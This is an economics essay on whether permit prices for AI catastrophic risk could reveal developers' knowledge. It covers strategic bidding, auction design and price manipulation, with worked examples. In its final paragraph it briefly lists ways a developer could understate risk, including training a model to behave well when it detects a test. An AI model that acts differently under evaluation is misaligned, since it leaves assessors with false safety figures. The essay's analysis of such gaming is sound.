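If the suspicions are right, staff will risk their jobs to trade on what they know, at least when the contract pays within days and concerns a fact they are sure of, such as a launch date. A safety researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster over the next decade has only an estimate, and would wait years to be paid. OpenAI also forbids staff to use confidential information in prediction markets, so employers try to keep out the traders who know the most. A company trading permits on its own account would have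 no employer to forbid it, although a regulator might.

### How a permit compares

The first difference is that a permit does not pay out if a catastrophe happens. If every developer's private probability of catastrophe rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a contract on the catastrophe would become roughly a hundred times as valuable, but the permit price in the three-developer example would not change. A permit banked for next year might even become about 1% less valuable to its holder, since a catastrophe would probably end the market. A permit's price can instead depend on the probability of a permit shortage, a reassessment or a new cap.

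Permits do better than prediction markets on resolution, when a contract is settled. According to *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), persistent market makers in a sample of prediction-market trades made 91.4% of their profit at settlement and the rest from trading beforehand. Traders with good information therefore depend on contracts being settled. A contract on an irreversible takeover by AI might never pay anyone, but permits would fall due every year, based on a figure that the assessors announce. A developer that correctly foresaw a reassessment could profit from it within a year or two.

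The small number of traders is a serious weakness. Averaging improves a forecast when many people make independent mistakes. If each trader's estimate is typically off by 1 point, the average of 1,000 independent estimates is off by about 0.03 points and the average of three by about 0.6. Developers who recruit from one another and read the same research would tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. Manski, like Wolfers and Zitzewitz, assumes that traders are price-takers, which three large companies cannot be.

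Permits are also harder to bet against than prediction contracts. Anyone who thinks a prediction contract is too expensive can take the other side. A developer that thinks permits are too expensive can sell only the ones it has, as in the two-year example, unless there is a futures market like the one for carbon permits. Even with futures, a developer could not profit from correctly believing that the assessors are wrong and will never find out.

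Finally, most demand for permits comes from developers that need them to operate. In the two-year example, A's private knowledge accounts for only 5 of the first year's 100 permits, and having to tie up money in banked permits weakens the signal further. With interest at 4%, A would bank about 3 permits instead of 5, and the price would rise by about $1.5 million instead of $2.5 million. At that rate, A would bank none if it expected its assessed risk to rise by less than 4 units on average.

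Yet the compliance motive is also the best argument for the analogy, because it avoids the problem raised by Milgrom and Stokey's theorem. Developers with different abatement costs gain from trading whatever they believe, so a permit market would not need careless bettors. It would also avoid the trouble with prices close to zero, since a permit might sell for $50 million, and whole-cent steps and small fees would hardly affect a price that high. The traders would be the best-informed companies in the industry, with billions of dollars at stake. On this view, a permit market is a reasonable prediction market, but it predicts the assessors' next decision.

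A regulator could ask traders to predict that decision directly, with a contract that pays $1 for every unit in A's assessed risk next year. If A privately saw a 50% chance of a rise from 80 units to 100, it would value the contract at $90, whatever its abatement costs. But A knows far more about its own systems than anyone else. B and C expect A to stay at 80 units, but if A offered them $85 for the contract, they would have good reason to suspect that A expected a rise, and to refuse to sell. They would still sell A permits, because they gain whenever the permit price is higher than their own cost of cutting another unit.

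## Strategic bidding by a few large developers

The three-developer example has assumed so far that developers treat the permit price as fixed. This is a reasonable approximation for a market with hundreds of companies but not for one with a handful. The number of developers in a permit market would depend on which ones the regulator required to hold permits, but most of them would probably be large enough to move the price. A developer that knows this may bid strategically, taking into account its own effect on the price or on future rules.

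Strategic bidding matters to an observer because it can change the price when nobody's costs or beliefs have changed. It may also help explain why there is sometimes hardly any trading in very small markets. Montero's survey, *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (2009), mentions a scheme from the early 1980s for trading water pollution rights on the Fox River in Wisconsin. The scheme seemed to offer large gains, but the only documented trade was between a paper mill and a municipal wastewater plant.

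### One dominant developer

The standard model comes from a 1984 paper by Robert Hahn, who had made the Los Angeles sulphur estimates. One large company trades with many small ones that take the price as given. The large company announces how many permits it will sell, and the small companies' purchases then determine the price. If it sells $x$ permits, or buys them when $x$ is negative, its best choice satisfies

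$$P - x\,C_f''(q_f) = C_m'(q_m)$$

where $C_m'$ is the large company's marginal abatement cost and $C_f''$ is the rate at which the small companies' combined marginal cost rises with their abatement $q_f$. The left-hand side is what the large company gains by selling one more permit, which is the price minus the amount it loses because the extra sale makes all its other permits cheaper. A price-taker ignores this loss and simply sets its marginal cost equal to the price.

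In the three-developer example, suppose A is the large company and B and C take the price as given. B and C have a combined unabated risk of 120 units, and their combined marginal cost rises by $1 million with each unit they cut. If A receives all 100 permits and sells $x$ of them, B and C must cut $120-x$ units, so the price is $120-x$ million dollars. A keeps $100-x$ permits and must cut $x-20$ units. Hahn's condition becomes $120-2x = x-20$, so A sells about 46.7 permits. It would sell 70 if it also took the price as given.

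| Who receives the 100 permits | A's trade | Price | A's marginal cost | Total cost of abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receives all of them | Sells 46.7 | $73.3 million | $26.7 million | $3,044 million |
| A receives 30, B and C 35 each | None | $50 million | $50 million | $2,500 million |
| B and C receive 50 each | Buys 20 | $40 million | $60 million | $2,600 million |

The developers' costs and beliefs are the same in all three rows. Only the regulator's allocation of permits changes, and in the standard model that has no effect on the price. Here each extra permit given to A raises the price by a third of a million dollars. An observer could mistake the rise from $50 million to $73.3 million for a sign that developers had become more worried or that safety had become harder. The price still equals B's and C's marginal cost, but in the first row it is nearly three times A's.

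A regulator could remove the distortion by giving A exactly 30 permits, the number A would use in a competitive market. But the regulator would already need to know A's costs to choose that number, and would then have little need for the price.

Montero describes work with Matti Liski on a market in which companies can bank permits, starting with a spare stock and using it up over several years. In their numerical example, a large company that starts with the whole stock raises the initial price by 55%. A large company that starts with none lowers the price by less than 5%, because the other companies know it will have to buy more permits later, so they hold on to theirs until then. If AI permits could be banked, an observer should therefore worry more about a dominant seller than a dominant buyer.

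A large developer might also want its rivals to pay more. Suppose A starts with 30 permits, and each permit it keeps from B and C brings it $15 million in profit from customers they can no longer serve. A would then buy 5 more permits than it would otherwise use, and the price would rise to $55 million. Montero doubts that an observer could detect this from trading volumes. In his example, giving the large company power over the product market as well raises both the product price and the permit price, but the company trades the same number of permits as before.

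The evidence from real markets is fairly reassuring. Four companies received 43% of the permits in the US sulphur dioxide market for 1995 to 1999, but Montero finds no sign that they used this position to move the price. They became heavy buyers from 2000, which rules out holding back permits to sell them at a higher price. Two of them had also sold about 2.6 million permits between them by the end of 2000, which a large buyer trying to keep the price down would not do. He points out, however, that nobody had formally tested whether the price equalled these companies' marginal costs. The four companies also traded with many smaller utilities, whereas an AI market would have few small traders or none.

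### Shading bids at an auction

If the regulator sold the permits instead of giving them away, developers would all be buyers and would want a low price. In a uniform-price auction, each bidder states how many permits it wants at each price, and everyone pays the price at which total demand equals supply. By asking for fewer permits, a bidder lowers the price of those it still buys, which economists call bid shading.

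Suppose the regulator auctions 100 permits, and B and C bid honestly. If A does too, it buys 30 permits at $50 million each and spends $1,250 million on abatement, for a total of $2,750 million. If A instead bids for only 20 permits, the price falls to $40 million. A then pays $800 million for permits and $1,800 million for abatement, saving $150 million overall. B and C each save $375 million without changing their bids. The regulator's revenue falls from $5 billion to $4 billion, and a journalist might report that developers had become less concerned about safety rules.

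If B and C also shade their bids, the price may fall further, and theory does not determine how far. As Montero explains, uniform-price auctions can have many equilibria. One gives the competitive price, but Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that others give prices far below it, even with many bidders. Two auctions with the same bidders, costs and beliefs could therefore end at different prices.

When developers trade with one another, sellers overstate what their permits are worth to them and buyers understate it, and the effects on the price can cancel out. Montero describes a model by Malueg and Yates in which every company behaves this way. In the model, companies trade less than they should, but the price equals the competitive price, whoever received the permits at the start. Montero attributes this partly to the model's restrictions on what companies can bid. If they could bid more freely,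 he expects many prices would again be possible. So when several large developers trade with each other, it is hard to predict even whether the price will be too high or too low.

### What traders can infer from prices in a small market

A market with few traders can still reveal what they know. In *Price Inference in Small Markets*, Rostek and Weretka (2012) study a uniform-price auction in which every trader can buy or sell and bids strategically. Each trader sees only a noisy signal of what the first unit of the good is worth to it. These values may be correlated across traders, so one trader's information can be useful to another.

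Rostek and Weretka's bidding formula shows how much trade falls when there are few traders. When traders' values are unrelated, each trader buys or sells a fraction $1-1/(I-1)$ of what it would trade if it took the price as given, where $I$ is the number of traders. The fraction is eight ninths for ten traders and one half for three. Correlation between traders' values reduces it further. If three traders' signals contain as much noise as real variation in value, the fraction is about a third at a correlation of 0.2 and zero at 0.5. The model has no equilibrium at correlations of 0.5 or higher.

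A trader who sees a high price takes it as a sign that permits are worth more to it too, so it cuts its purchases only slightly. Its rivals' trades then move the price a lot, so the rivals shade their bids even more. AI developers would probably have correlated values, since they build similar systems and would face the same assessors. Trading in their permit market could therefore collapse when they had the most to learn from each other.

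As long as the market works, the price depends only on the average of all the traders' signals. Rostek and Weretka prove that this gives each trader everything it could learn from the others if and only if the values of every pair of traders are equally correlated. Suppose that A and B use similar training methods, and so do C and D. A would learn more from B's signal than from C's, but the price gives both the same weight, so A can't recover what B knows. This problem can't arise in the model with three traders, because the model requires each trader's average correlation with the others to be the same, and with three traders this makes all the correlations equal.

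Adding traders can even make the price less informative. In one of Rostek and Weretka's examples, traders sit around a circle and have values similar to their neighbours'. As the circle grows, the price first becomes more informative to each trader and then less, because distant traders' signals increasingly outweigh those of the trader's neighbours.

These results describe what traders can learn by combining the price with their own signals. An outside observer has no such signal and, even knowing every constant in the model, could infer from the price only the average of the developers' signals about what permits were worth to them. So even if the market aggregates information perfectly, the observer may be unable to separate developers' costs from their beliefs about risk.

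A large trader may also hide some of its private information by limiting its trades to reduce their effect on the price. The two-year example assumed that A ignored this effect, and A's private expectation of a reassessment raised the first year's price to $52.5 million. Suppose instead that A takes the effect into account, and that A receives 30 free permits each year while B and C receive 35 each. A still banks 5 permits, but it buys only 1.7 of them from B and C and frees the other 3.3 by cutting its own risk further. The price rises to only $51.7 million, so an observer who treated A as a price-taker would underestimate its private expectation by a third.

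### Bidding to influence future rules

Developers may also care about the permit price because regulators watch it. The regulator in Surat, for example, tightened its cap after seeing low prices. A company that understands this has a reason to keep the price high.

*Dynamic environmental policy with strategic firms* (Moledina et al., 2003) models this behaviour. In the model, the regulator does not know companies' abatement costs and updates its policy according to the industry's past performance, assuming that companies are not acting strategically. This gives companies that trade permits an incentive to make the price artificially high so that the regulator will issue more permits later.

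Suppose the regulator in the AI example wants the price to be $50 million, its estimate of the harm from one unit of risk. A starts with 30 free permits. It buys 10 more from B and C than it needs and abates only 40 units, which pushes the price up to $60 million. The regulator sees a price of $60 million at 100 units of abatement and concludes that abatement costs are 20% higher than they really are. To bring the price back to $50 million, it raises next year's cap from 100 permits to about 117. The true price then falls to about $42 million.

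This manoeuvre costs A $150 million in the first year. If A gets the same share of the free permits in the second year, it saves about $243 million, which more than covers that cost. B and C also gain, so they would have no reason to complain. The totals would look normal, since developers surrender all 100 permits and no stock of unused ones builds up. To detect the manoeuvre, the regulator would have to notice that A was paying $60 million a permit when it could have cut its own risk for $40 million a unit.

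D'Amato and Dijkstra, in *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, point out that the result for permits is ambiguous. Every company gains from a high price if it leads the regulator to issue more permits, but a company that buys permits has to pay that price until then. The regulator in the model by Moledina and colleagues is also naive, and a real one would probably learn to give the price less weight. The incentive would even reverse if the regulator treated high prices as a sign of danger and lowered the cap.

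D'Amato and Dijkstra model a single company with a quota it cannot trade. If the regulator sets the quota after the company has chosen its technology, a cleaner technology leads to a stricter quota, so the company invests less in it. An AI developer might similarly avoid cheaper safety methods if it expected the regulator to respond by tightening the cap. The permit price would then accurately reflect abatement costs, but developers would have deliberately kept those costs high.

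A company may also buy permits to look as if it needs them. In *Trading for the future* (Harstad and Eskeland, 2010), companies do this because the government tends to give more permits in future to companies that appear to need them. These purchases raise the price above marginal cost. If the social cost of pollution is high and the government intervenes often, the distortion can outweigh the gains from trade, and non-tradable permits would be better.

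For example, suppose each permit a developer holds this year earns it a tenth of a permit free next year, worth $5 million. The cap still requires 100 units of abatement, so if all three developers expect this reward, their marginal cost stays at $50 million while the permit price rises to $55 million. If only A expects it, the price is $52.5 million and A's marginal cost is $47.5 million. The market then no longer cuts risk at the lowest cost, because A abates too little and the others too much.

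This kind of signalling would be most dangerous at the start of an AI permit market, when regulators would have little experience of what safety costs and developers would expect the early figures to influence the rules for years.

### The sulphur dioxide auctions

The Environmental Protection Agency ran a small annual auction in the US sulphur dioxide market, with rules that rewarded companies for misstating their costs. After the agency had sold its own permits, it matched the private seller with the lowest asking price to the highest remaining bidder, the next-lowest seller to the next-highest bidder, and so on. Each seller received its buyer's bid. If two sellers asked for $100 and $120 and two buyers bid $200 and $150, the first seller would get $200 and the second $150. A seller could therefore get a higher price by asking for less, even less than it would cost to replace the permit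 by cutting emissions.

Cason (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives*, tested this in the laboratory with the roles reversed, because buying is easier to explain to volunteers. Several buyers competed for one item. The highest bidder won if the bid was above a secret, random asking price, and paid that price instead of the bid. Since the asking price was on average half the winning bid, it made sense to bid more than the item was worth. With $N$ risk-neutral buyers, the best bid is $2N/(N+1)$ times the item's value, which is 1.5 times with three buyers and about 1.7 times with six. More competition therefore moves bids further from the item's value, whereas in an ordinary auction it moves them closer.

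The volunteers overbid. With experienced buyers, the average winning bid was $8.43 in groups of three and $9.48 in groups of six, while the theory predicted $6.93 and $8.95. Depending on the group, buyers obtained 18% to 59% of the possible gains from trade, compared with a predicted 69% to 87%. Their bids matched the theory well when they played against computers that followed it, so Cason suspects that they overbid in reaction to a few aggressive bidders.

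In *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, Cason and Plott (1996) compared the EPA's auction rules with a uniform-price auction in twelve laboratory markets. The uniform-price auction was more efficient, gave more accurate price information, and led traders to state their values and costs more truthfully. Cason and Plott blame the EPA's rules for giving traders strong incentives to manipulate.

However, Joskow and colleagues replied that the flaws in the auction had no effect on actual market prices, except possibly in the first auctions, when private trading was just starting. They pointed out that the auctions handled only about 2.8% of permits and that utilities could trade privately at any time, so a seller with a buyer willing to pay the market price had no reason to accept less at an auction. They added that the flaws might have mattered if there had been no other way to trade.

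An AI market might be closer to that case. With three developers, there may be no steady private trade to correct the price from a badly designed auction, and that price could be the only one observers see. Politics can also shape the auction rules. The sulphur auction's pay-your-bid design came from congressional staff who, according to one account that Joskow and colleagues cite, wanted to raise as much money as possible for sellers in the Midwest. Richard Schmalensee, who worked on the policy for the Bush administration, spent hours trying to convince them that buyers would bid less than the most they were willing to pay, but they accused him of not understanding basic economics.

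### Southern California's permit market

In 1994 the Los Angeles region opened RECLAIM, a market in permits to emit nitrogen oxides, with 390 participants. Each permit allowed one pound of emissions in a given year. Permits for use in 2000 sold for an average of $2.25 in 1999 and $21.11 in 2000, the year of California's electricity crisis.

Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, suspected that some power companies wanted permits to be expensive. In California's electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand set the price for a large area, often the whole state. A plant emitting 5 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour would need about $11 of permits for each megawatt-hour at the 1999 price and about $106 at the 2000 price. If its owner used the higher permit cost to justify a higher bid, and that bid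 set the market price, the owner's other plants would all earn more, including those outside Los Angeles that needed no permits.

The data fit this suspicion. Companies with plants inside and outside the region paid 21% to 30% more than other buyers for 2000 and 2001 permits, but no more than others for earlier years' permits. The average trade shrank from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, as one would expect if some buyers only wanted proof of a high price. Power companies also seemed to account for the full cost of fuel in their electricity bids, but only part of the cost of permits.

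Kolstad and Wolak call their results "far from conclusive". Permits had also become scarce, since they had outnumbered emissions until 1999 and the authorities reduced the number every year. Dirty plants may have run more than expected because power lines could not bring in enough electricity from elsewhere. Montero suggests that generators in a hurry to sell electricity may have bargained poorly, although he admits that this doesn't fit all the findings. He also asks how a generator could have explained why it always paid more than everyone else.

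Whatever the explanation, the episode shows that a company doesn't have to be large to gain from a high permit price. It needs a thin market, where private deals can take place at different prices, and someone who will accept the permit price as proof of its costs. For an AI developer, that someone could be a government customer that reimburses its costs plus a margin. Kolstad and Wolak recommend regular, anonymous trading at a single price, which would stop a company from paying more than others to create evidence of high costs. With three developers, though, bid shading would still be a problem.

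### Auctions that reward honest bids

In 1977 Evan Kwerel proposed a way for a regulator to get companies to report their costs truthfully. The regulator would ask companies for their costs, use the answers to decide how many permits to issue, and promise to buy back spare permits at a price based on the same answers. If companies overstate their costs, the buy-back price rises and keeps permits expensive. If they understate them, the regulator issues too few permits, which also makes permits expensive. A company that must buy its permits therefore does best by telling the truth, as long as it expects others to do so.

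In Montero's 2008 auction mechanism, each company does best by bidding truthfully, whatever the others do. The regulator runs a uniform-price auction and then gives each company a rebate calculated from the other companies' bids. After the rebate, each company has paid what its permits would have been worth to the others.

In the AI example, if B and C bid honestly, the first permit A takes from them is worth $20 million to them, and each additional permit is worth $1 million more than the last. The table shows A's total cost, including abatement, if it bids to end up with 20, 30 or 40 permits.

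| Permits A ends up with | Ordinary uniform-price auction | Auction with Montero's rebate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,600 million | $2,400 million |
| 30 (honest bid) | $2,750 million | $2,300 million |
| 40 | $3,200 million | $2,400 million |

The rebate makes an honest bid A's cheapest choice. The developers with the most influence over the price get the largest rebates. When Montero applied the mechanism to five polluters on the Bio-Bio river in Chile, the rebates ranged from $38 for a small wastewater plant to $577,913 for a paper mill.

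The mechanism is meant to distribute permits efficiently, and does so even if companies collude. If all of them form a cartel, one member bids for the whole group, obtains every permit at a price of zero, and shares them out. The permits still go where they are most useful, but an observer can no longer learn anything from the price. Three developers could form such a cartel much more easily than 390.

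Even without a cartel, an honest bid shows only how much a permit is worth to the developer. A developer's fear of its own losses would still be indistinguishable from a lower assessed risk, and a danger that it expected to go undiscovered and cost it nothing would not affect the bid. The mechanism removes the incentive to misstate the permit's value but doesn't separate the reasons for that value. To elicit the developer's belief about catastrophic risk, a regulator would need payments that depended on whether the catastrophe happened.

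The guarantee of honest bidding also holds only within a single auction. If the regulator used the bids to set next year's cap, A would again have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

The table below shows how each motive affects the price. The dollar amounts are from the three-developer example, and the baseline is a competitive price of $50 million unless stated otherwise.

| Motive | Effect on the price | Size |
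|---|---|---|
| A large seller holds back permits | Raises it | $73.3 million |
| A large buyer or bidder asks for too few | Lowers it | $40 million |
| A developer wants rivals to pay more | Raises it | $55 million |
| A developer hides its private news | Reduces the response to the news | $51.7 million instead of $52.5 million |
| A developer wants a looser cap | Raises it | $60 million |
| Developers want to show that they need permits | Raises it | $55 million |
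| Sellers compete for high bids under the sulphur auction rules | Lowers asking prices | Little or no effect on the wider market |
| A company wants to justify higher product prices | Raises it | Some buyers in California paid 21% to 30% more |

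## Manipulation of the price and of the risk estimates behind it

Strategic bidders want to buy permits cheaply, sell them at a high price, or receive more of them later. A manipulator wants observers to draw a wrong conclusion and may accept a loss on permits to achieve this. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the trader would make the same trade if nobody outside the market saw the price. A large seller would still hold back permits to raise their price, but a developer trying to persuade a regulator that safety is expensive would not buy them, so its purchase is manipulation as well as strategic bidding.

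A manipulator can trade permits to change the price, or lower a developer's assessed risk on paper.

### Who would want to move the price

A developer about to go public would probably prefer a low permit price, since investors might read a high one as a sign of danger or of expensive regulation. A developer lobbying against a stricter law, or a government that wants credit for making AI safe, would probably prefer a low price too. A campaign group that wants a pause in AI development might prefer a high price, as might an investor who has bet against AI companies' shares or a developer that expects an alarmed government to hold back its rivals.

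### What it would cost

Suppose an outsider buys 20 of the 100 permits in the three-developer example and leaves them unused. The developers must then cut 120 units instead of 100, and the price rises from $50 million to $60 million. The 20 permits cost the outsider $1.2 billion. If permits expire at the end of the year, the outsider loses all of it. If the regulator allows banking, the outsider can sell the permits the following year, but the extra supply lowers that year's price to $40 million, so the outsider gets back only $800 million. With banking, the price is misleadingly high in the first year and misleadingly low in the second.

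A developer can do this much more cheaply, because it can use the permits it buys. When A bought 10 extra permits to make safety look expensive, it raised the price to the same $60 million at a net loss of only $150 million. If A instead sells 10 of its 30 permits and cuts 60 units of risk rather than 50, the price falls to $40 million and A is again $150 million worse off.

In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that rate the company takes in $150 million in less than a day and $1.2 billion in about a week. The permit prices are invented, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the expense alone would not stop a large developer.

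Evidence from prediction markets gives some idea of how much a manipulator might have to spend to influence news coverage. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, linked 173.7 million trades to 6,990 news articles. They found 44,976 occasions when heavy one-sided trading accompanied a price move of at least five percentage points. In the days after such a move, journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than in comparable periods for the same market. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that moving a market five points and having the move cited takes roughly $0.7 million to $1.0 million of trading. The figure is similar for obscure and prominent markets, because obscure ones are cheaper to move but journalists seldom quote them.

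They do not claim that anyone manipulated these markets, and the same news could have caused both the trading and the articles. Still, citations depended much more on how prominent a market already was than on how far its price had moved. A permit price for AI catastrophe would probably be prominent from its first day. Articles that quoted a manipulated price would stay online even if the price soon recovered.

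### Experiments with manipulators

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an early laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) in which manipulation had no effect on price accuracy. The asset paid one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the rest knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out the answer. The experimenters paid some traders more if the median price was higher, which gave them a reason to push the price up, but the other traders allowed for this.

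*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2007) describes a later experiment that added observers who could not trade and had to forecast the asset's value from the price alone. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who forecast a particular target value. They tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) offers an explanation that builds on a standard model of informed trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In the basic version of Kyle's model, informed traders pay to learn what an asset is worth and profit at the expense of noise traders. Suppose a single informed trader would earn $500,000, and its trades would remove half of the uncertainty about the asset's value. Two informed traders would compete and earn about $236,000 each,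 but their trades would remove two thirds of the uncertainty. If the research costs each trader $300,000, only one will do it.

If manipulators then double the typical size of the uninformed trading, every informed trader's profit doubles, so two of them can earn about $471,000 each and cover their costs. The manipulators therefore make the price more accurate. In Hanson and Oprea's version, other traders do not know which price the manipulator is aiming for. They correct for its average aim, so that average does not affect the price, but their uncertainty about the actual aim leads to more research.

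Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* acknowledges that any particular manipulator can move the price by trading. It claims only that prices are more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want, when traders know that manipulators may be present. An observer of the permit market would have one price to interpret, perhaps in the one year when a developer was preparing to sell shares, so an improvement on average would give little assurance that this price was accurate.

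Deck and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which gave a much worse result. Eight participants traded an asset worth either 100 or 0, and each had a hint that was correct two-thirds of the time. In most rounds of one treatment, the market also included a manipulator who knew the true value and held a third of the money. Instead of trading profits, the manipulator received a payment that grew with the amount outside forecasters bet on the wrong outcome.

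| | No manipulators | No manipulators, more cash | Manipulators in 16 of 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Forecasters new to the experiment would have done better to ignore the market, because they tended to bet against the true outcome. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, although they had no reason to try. Offers to buy and sell remained informative when completed trades did not, because the manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but placed only 22% of the offers.

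Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so it shows what can happen but not how often. But a manipulator with a third of the money, which would be extreme in an election market, would be ordinary in a market of three developers. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports compatible results from computer simulations, in which large traders with biased views shifted the price in proportion to their share of the market's money. The effect lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd and learned slowly.

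### How long a false price lasts

The best field evidence comes from Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet with a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly pushed each market's price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. They then tracked how quickly other traders closed the gap of about ten points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

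| Time after the bets | Gap in average price | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The bets contained no information, yet more than half of their effect remained after two months. This contradicts the view Wolfers and Zitzewitz expressed in a 2004 survey of prediction markets that manipulation has little effect beyond a short transition.

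Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders partly revise their opinions towards the market price. If traders fully adopted the price as their opinion, a false price would never revert, because everyone would believe it. Markets with an above-average number of traders closed 33% of the gap in a week, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, closed 47%, compared with 23% for the others, although that difference was only weakly significant. Traders who could look up another estimate seem to have relied less on the price.

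These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up with 110 markets in a currency convertible into dollars gave similar results over six days, at an average cost of $15.72 a bet. It's hard to know how far these results apply to a market where one permit costs $50 million. Larger traders might correct errors faster. But Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effect of an equal push on the price would last longer in a high-value market, because undoing it would be expensive and other traders would take a costly trade as a sign of real knowledge. If A bought $600 million of permits, for example, B and C would surely wonder what A knew.

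Suspicion of manipulation can also make a price less useful. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022) tested whether people playing managers would base decisions on a market that someone might be manipulating. The managers made too little use of the information in the price, and their suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when no manipulator was present. A regulator that expected developers to manipulate the permit price could likewise make too little use of it, even if no developer had done so.

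### Traders who cannot profit from the truth

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders who can profit by betting correctly against a manipulator. But in a permit market, traders who know about a hidden danger can profit from that knowledge only if it helps them predict what permits will be worth.

Suppose A's true risk is 20 units higher than its assessed risk, and a manipulator is holding this year's price at $50 million. If there is a 50% chance that the assessors will find the extra risk by next year, the expected price next year is $55 million. An outsider who knows about the risk can then make about $5 million on the first permit it buys and banks, and its buying pushes the price up. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the danger is the same, but next year's expected price is $50.5 million. That 1% return is less than a savings account might pay, so the outsider doesn't buy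 and the false price survives.

The benign result therefore applies only in part. Manipulation might well prompt traders to do more research into what the assessors will decide next, making the price a better forecast of those decisions. But it would not prompt research into dangers that the assessors were unlikely to find, and other traders would not oppose a developer that wanted to keep the public calm about those dangers.

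A reader of *Rah Price Manipulators* asked how an insider with true but unverifiable information could ever move the price if other traders can neutralise a manipulator. Hanson replied that either can move the price by trading, and that the correction happens only on average. In a permit market, the assessors' published figures would serve as a reference for traders, as Metaculus did for Manifold. Traders who trusted those figures would resist a developer's well-founded alarm as well as a manipulator's false one.

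### When the regulator acts on the price

A regulator that treated the permit price as an alarm would change what the price meant. In the two-year example, this year's price rises by $0.25 million for each unit by which A expects its assessed risk to increase. A regulator that knew this might treat every $1 million above $50 million as a warning of four more units and cut next year's cap by four permits to make up for them. The rule sounds sensible, but it produces a spiral:

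1. A learns bad news about its own system and buys permits to bank, so the price rises.
2. Traders know the regulator's rule and expect a smaller cap next year.
3. They buy permits now too, and the price rises again.
4. The regulator infers still more danger and plans a deeper cut.

An expected cut of four permits raises this year's price by $1 million, which is exactly the rise that triggers a cut of four permits. Any increase that traders expect is therefore self-fulfilling. Suppose nobody has any bad news, but all the traders come to expect a price of $60 million. They bank 20 permits, the regulator cuts the cap from 100 to 60, and the price is $60 million in both years. An expected price of $50 million or $70 million would be self-fulfilling too. If A does have bad news, the price keeps climbing until the regulator has no more permits to cut.

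A milder rule of two permits for each $1 million would avoid the spiral but double the effect of A's news. If A expected 10 more units, the price would rise by $5 million instead of $2.5 million. An observer could correct for this if they knew the rule, but not if they had to guess how the regulator would react.

If the regulator reacts too strongly, a manipulator can make money. Goldstein and Guembel (2008) showed something similar for company shares. A speculator with no information sells borrowed shares, and managers take the falling price as bad news and cancel a good investment. The company becomes less valuable, and the speculator buys the shares back for less. With permits, the speculator would buy instead of sell. Suppose the regulator cuts next year's cap by five permits for each $1 million increase in the permit price, and an outsider buys 20 permits, pushing the price to $60 million.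 The regulator cuts next year's cap by 50, and the outsider sells its permits for $65 million each, a profit of $100 million. Other traders would probably see the same opportunity and push this year's price higher still.

The regulator might respond to an alarming price by removing the danger instead of cutting the cap. If traders expect this, the price may not rise at all. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) analyses this problem for bank supervisors and company directors who watch share prices to decide when to step in. It finds that when supervisors act on prices, prices adjust to reflect the expected action and may become less informative.

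The same thing can happen in the two-year example. Suppose the regulator orders a safety fix that removes 20 units whenever it thinks A's assessed risk is about to rise by more than 10 units. If A expects 4 more units, the regulator has no reason to act and the price is $51 million. If A expects 24 more units and the fix, it plans for only 4 and the price is again $51 million. The regulator can't tell from that price whether to order the fix. If it does nothing in the second case, A will need permits for all 24 units and the price will rise to $56 million, which would show that the regulator should have acted. But once traders expect it to act, the price falls back to $51 million.

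The regulator can escape this circle if it has some information of its own. Assessors who could tell a rise of 4 units from one of 24 would know which case they were in, and the regulator could then get the detail from the price. For this reason, Bond and colleagues call market information and the supervisor's information complementary. In an earlier abstract of the work, Goldstein, Bond and Prescott state that proposals to supervise banks by their market prices are feasible only if the gap between what the market knows and what the supervisor knows is not too large. Permit prices would therefore be least reliable for a regulator that hoped to use them to make up for weak assessors.

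People also have less reason to trade on what they know if they expect the regulator to act. Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue in a preliminary draft, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, that speculators have less reason to trade on their information when the government learns from the price. An outsider who discovered A's 24 units and paid $55 million a permit would lose money as soon as the regulator ordered the fix, despite being right about the danger.

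### Understating the risk

A trader can also corrupt a market by tampering with what determines the payout. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts that paid according to the price of a cryptocurrency. Manipulators moved the cryptocurrency's price to win their bets, which cost other bettors money and made that price less informative. In July 2026 Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price over time, and the study finds that manipulation then fell sharply.

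In a permit market, a developer could understate its assessed risk by choosing favourable tests, training a model to behave well when it detects a test, withholding bad results from assessors, or steering work towards a lenient evaluator. Averaging several assessments over the year would at least stop a developer from looking safe only on the day of the assessment.

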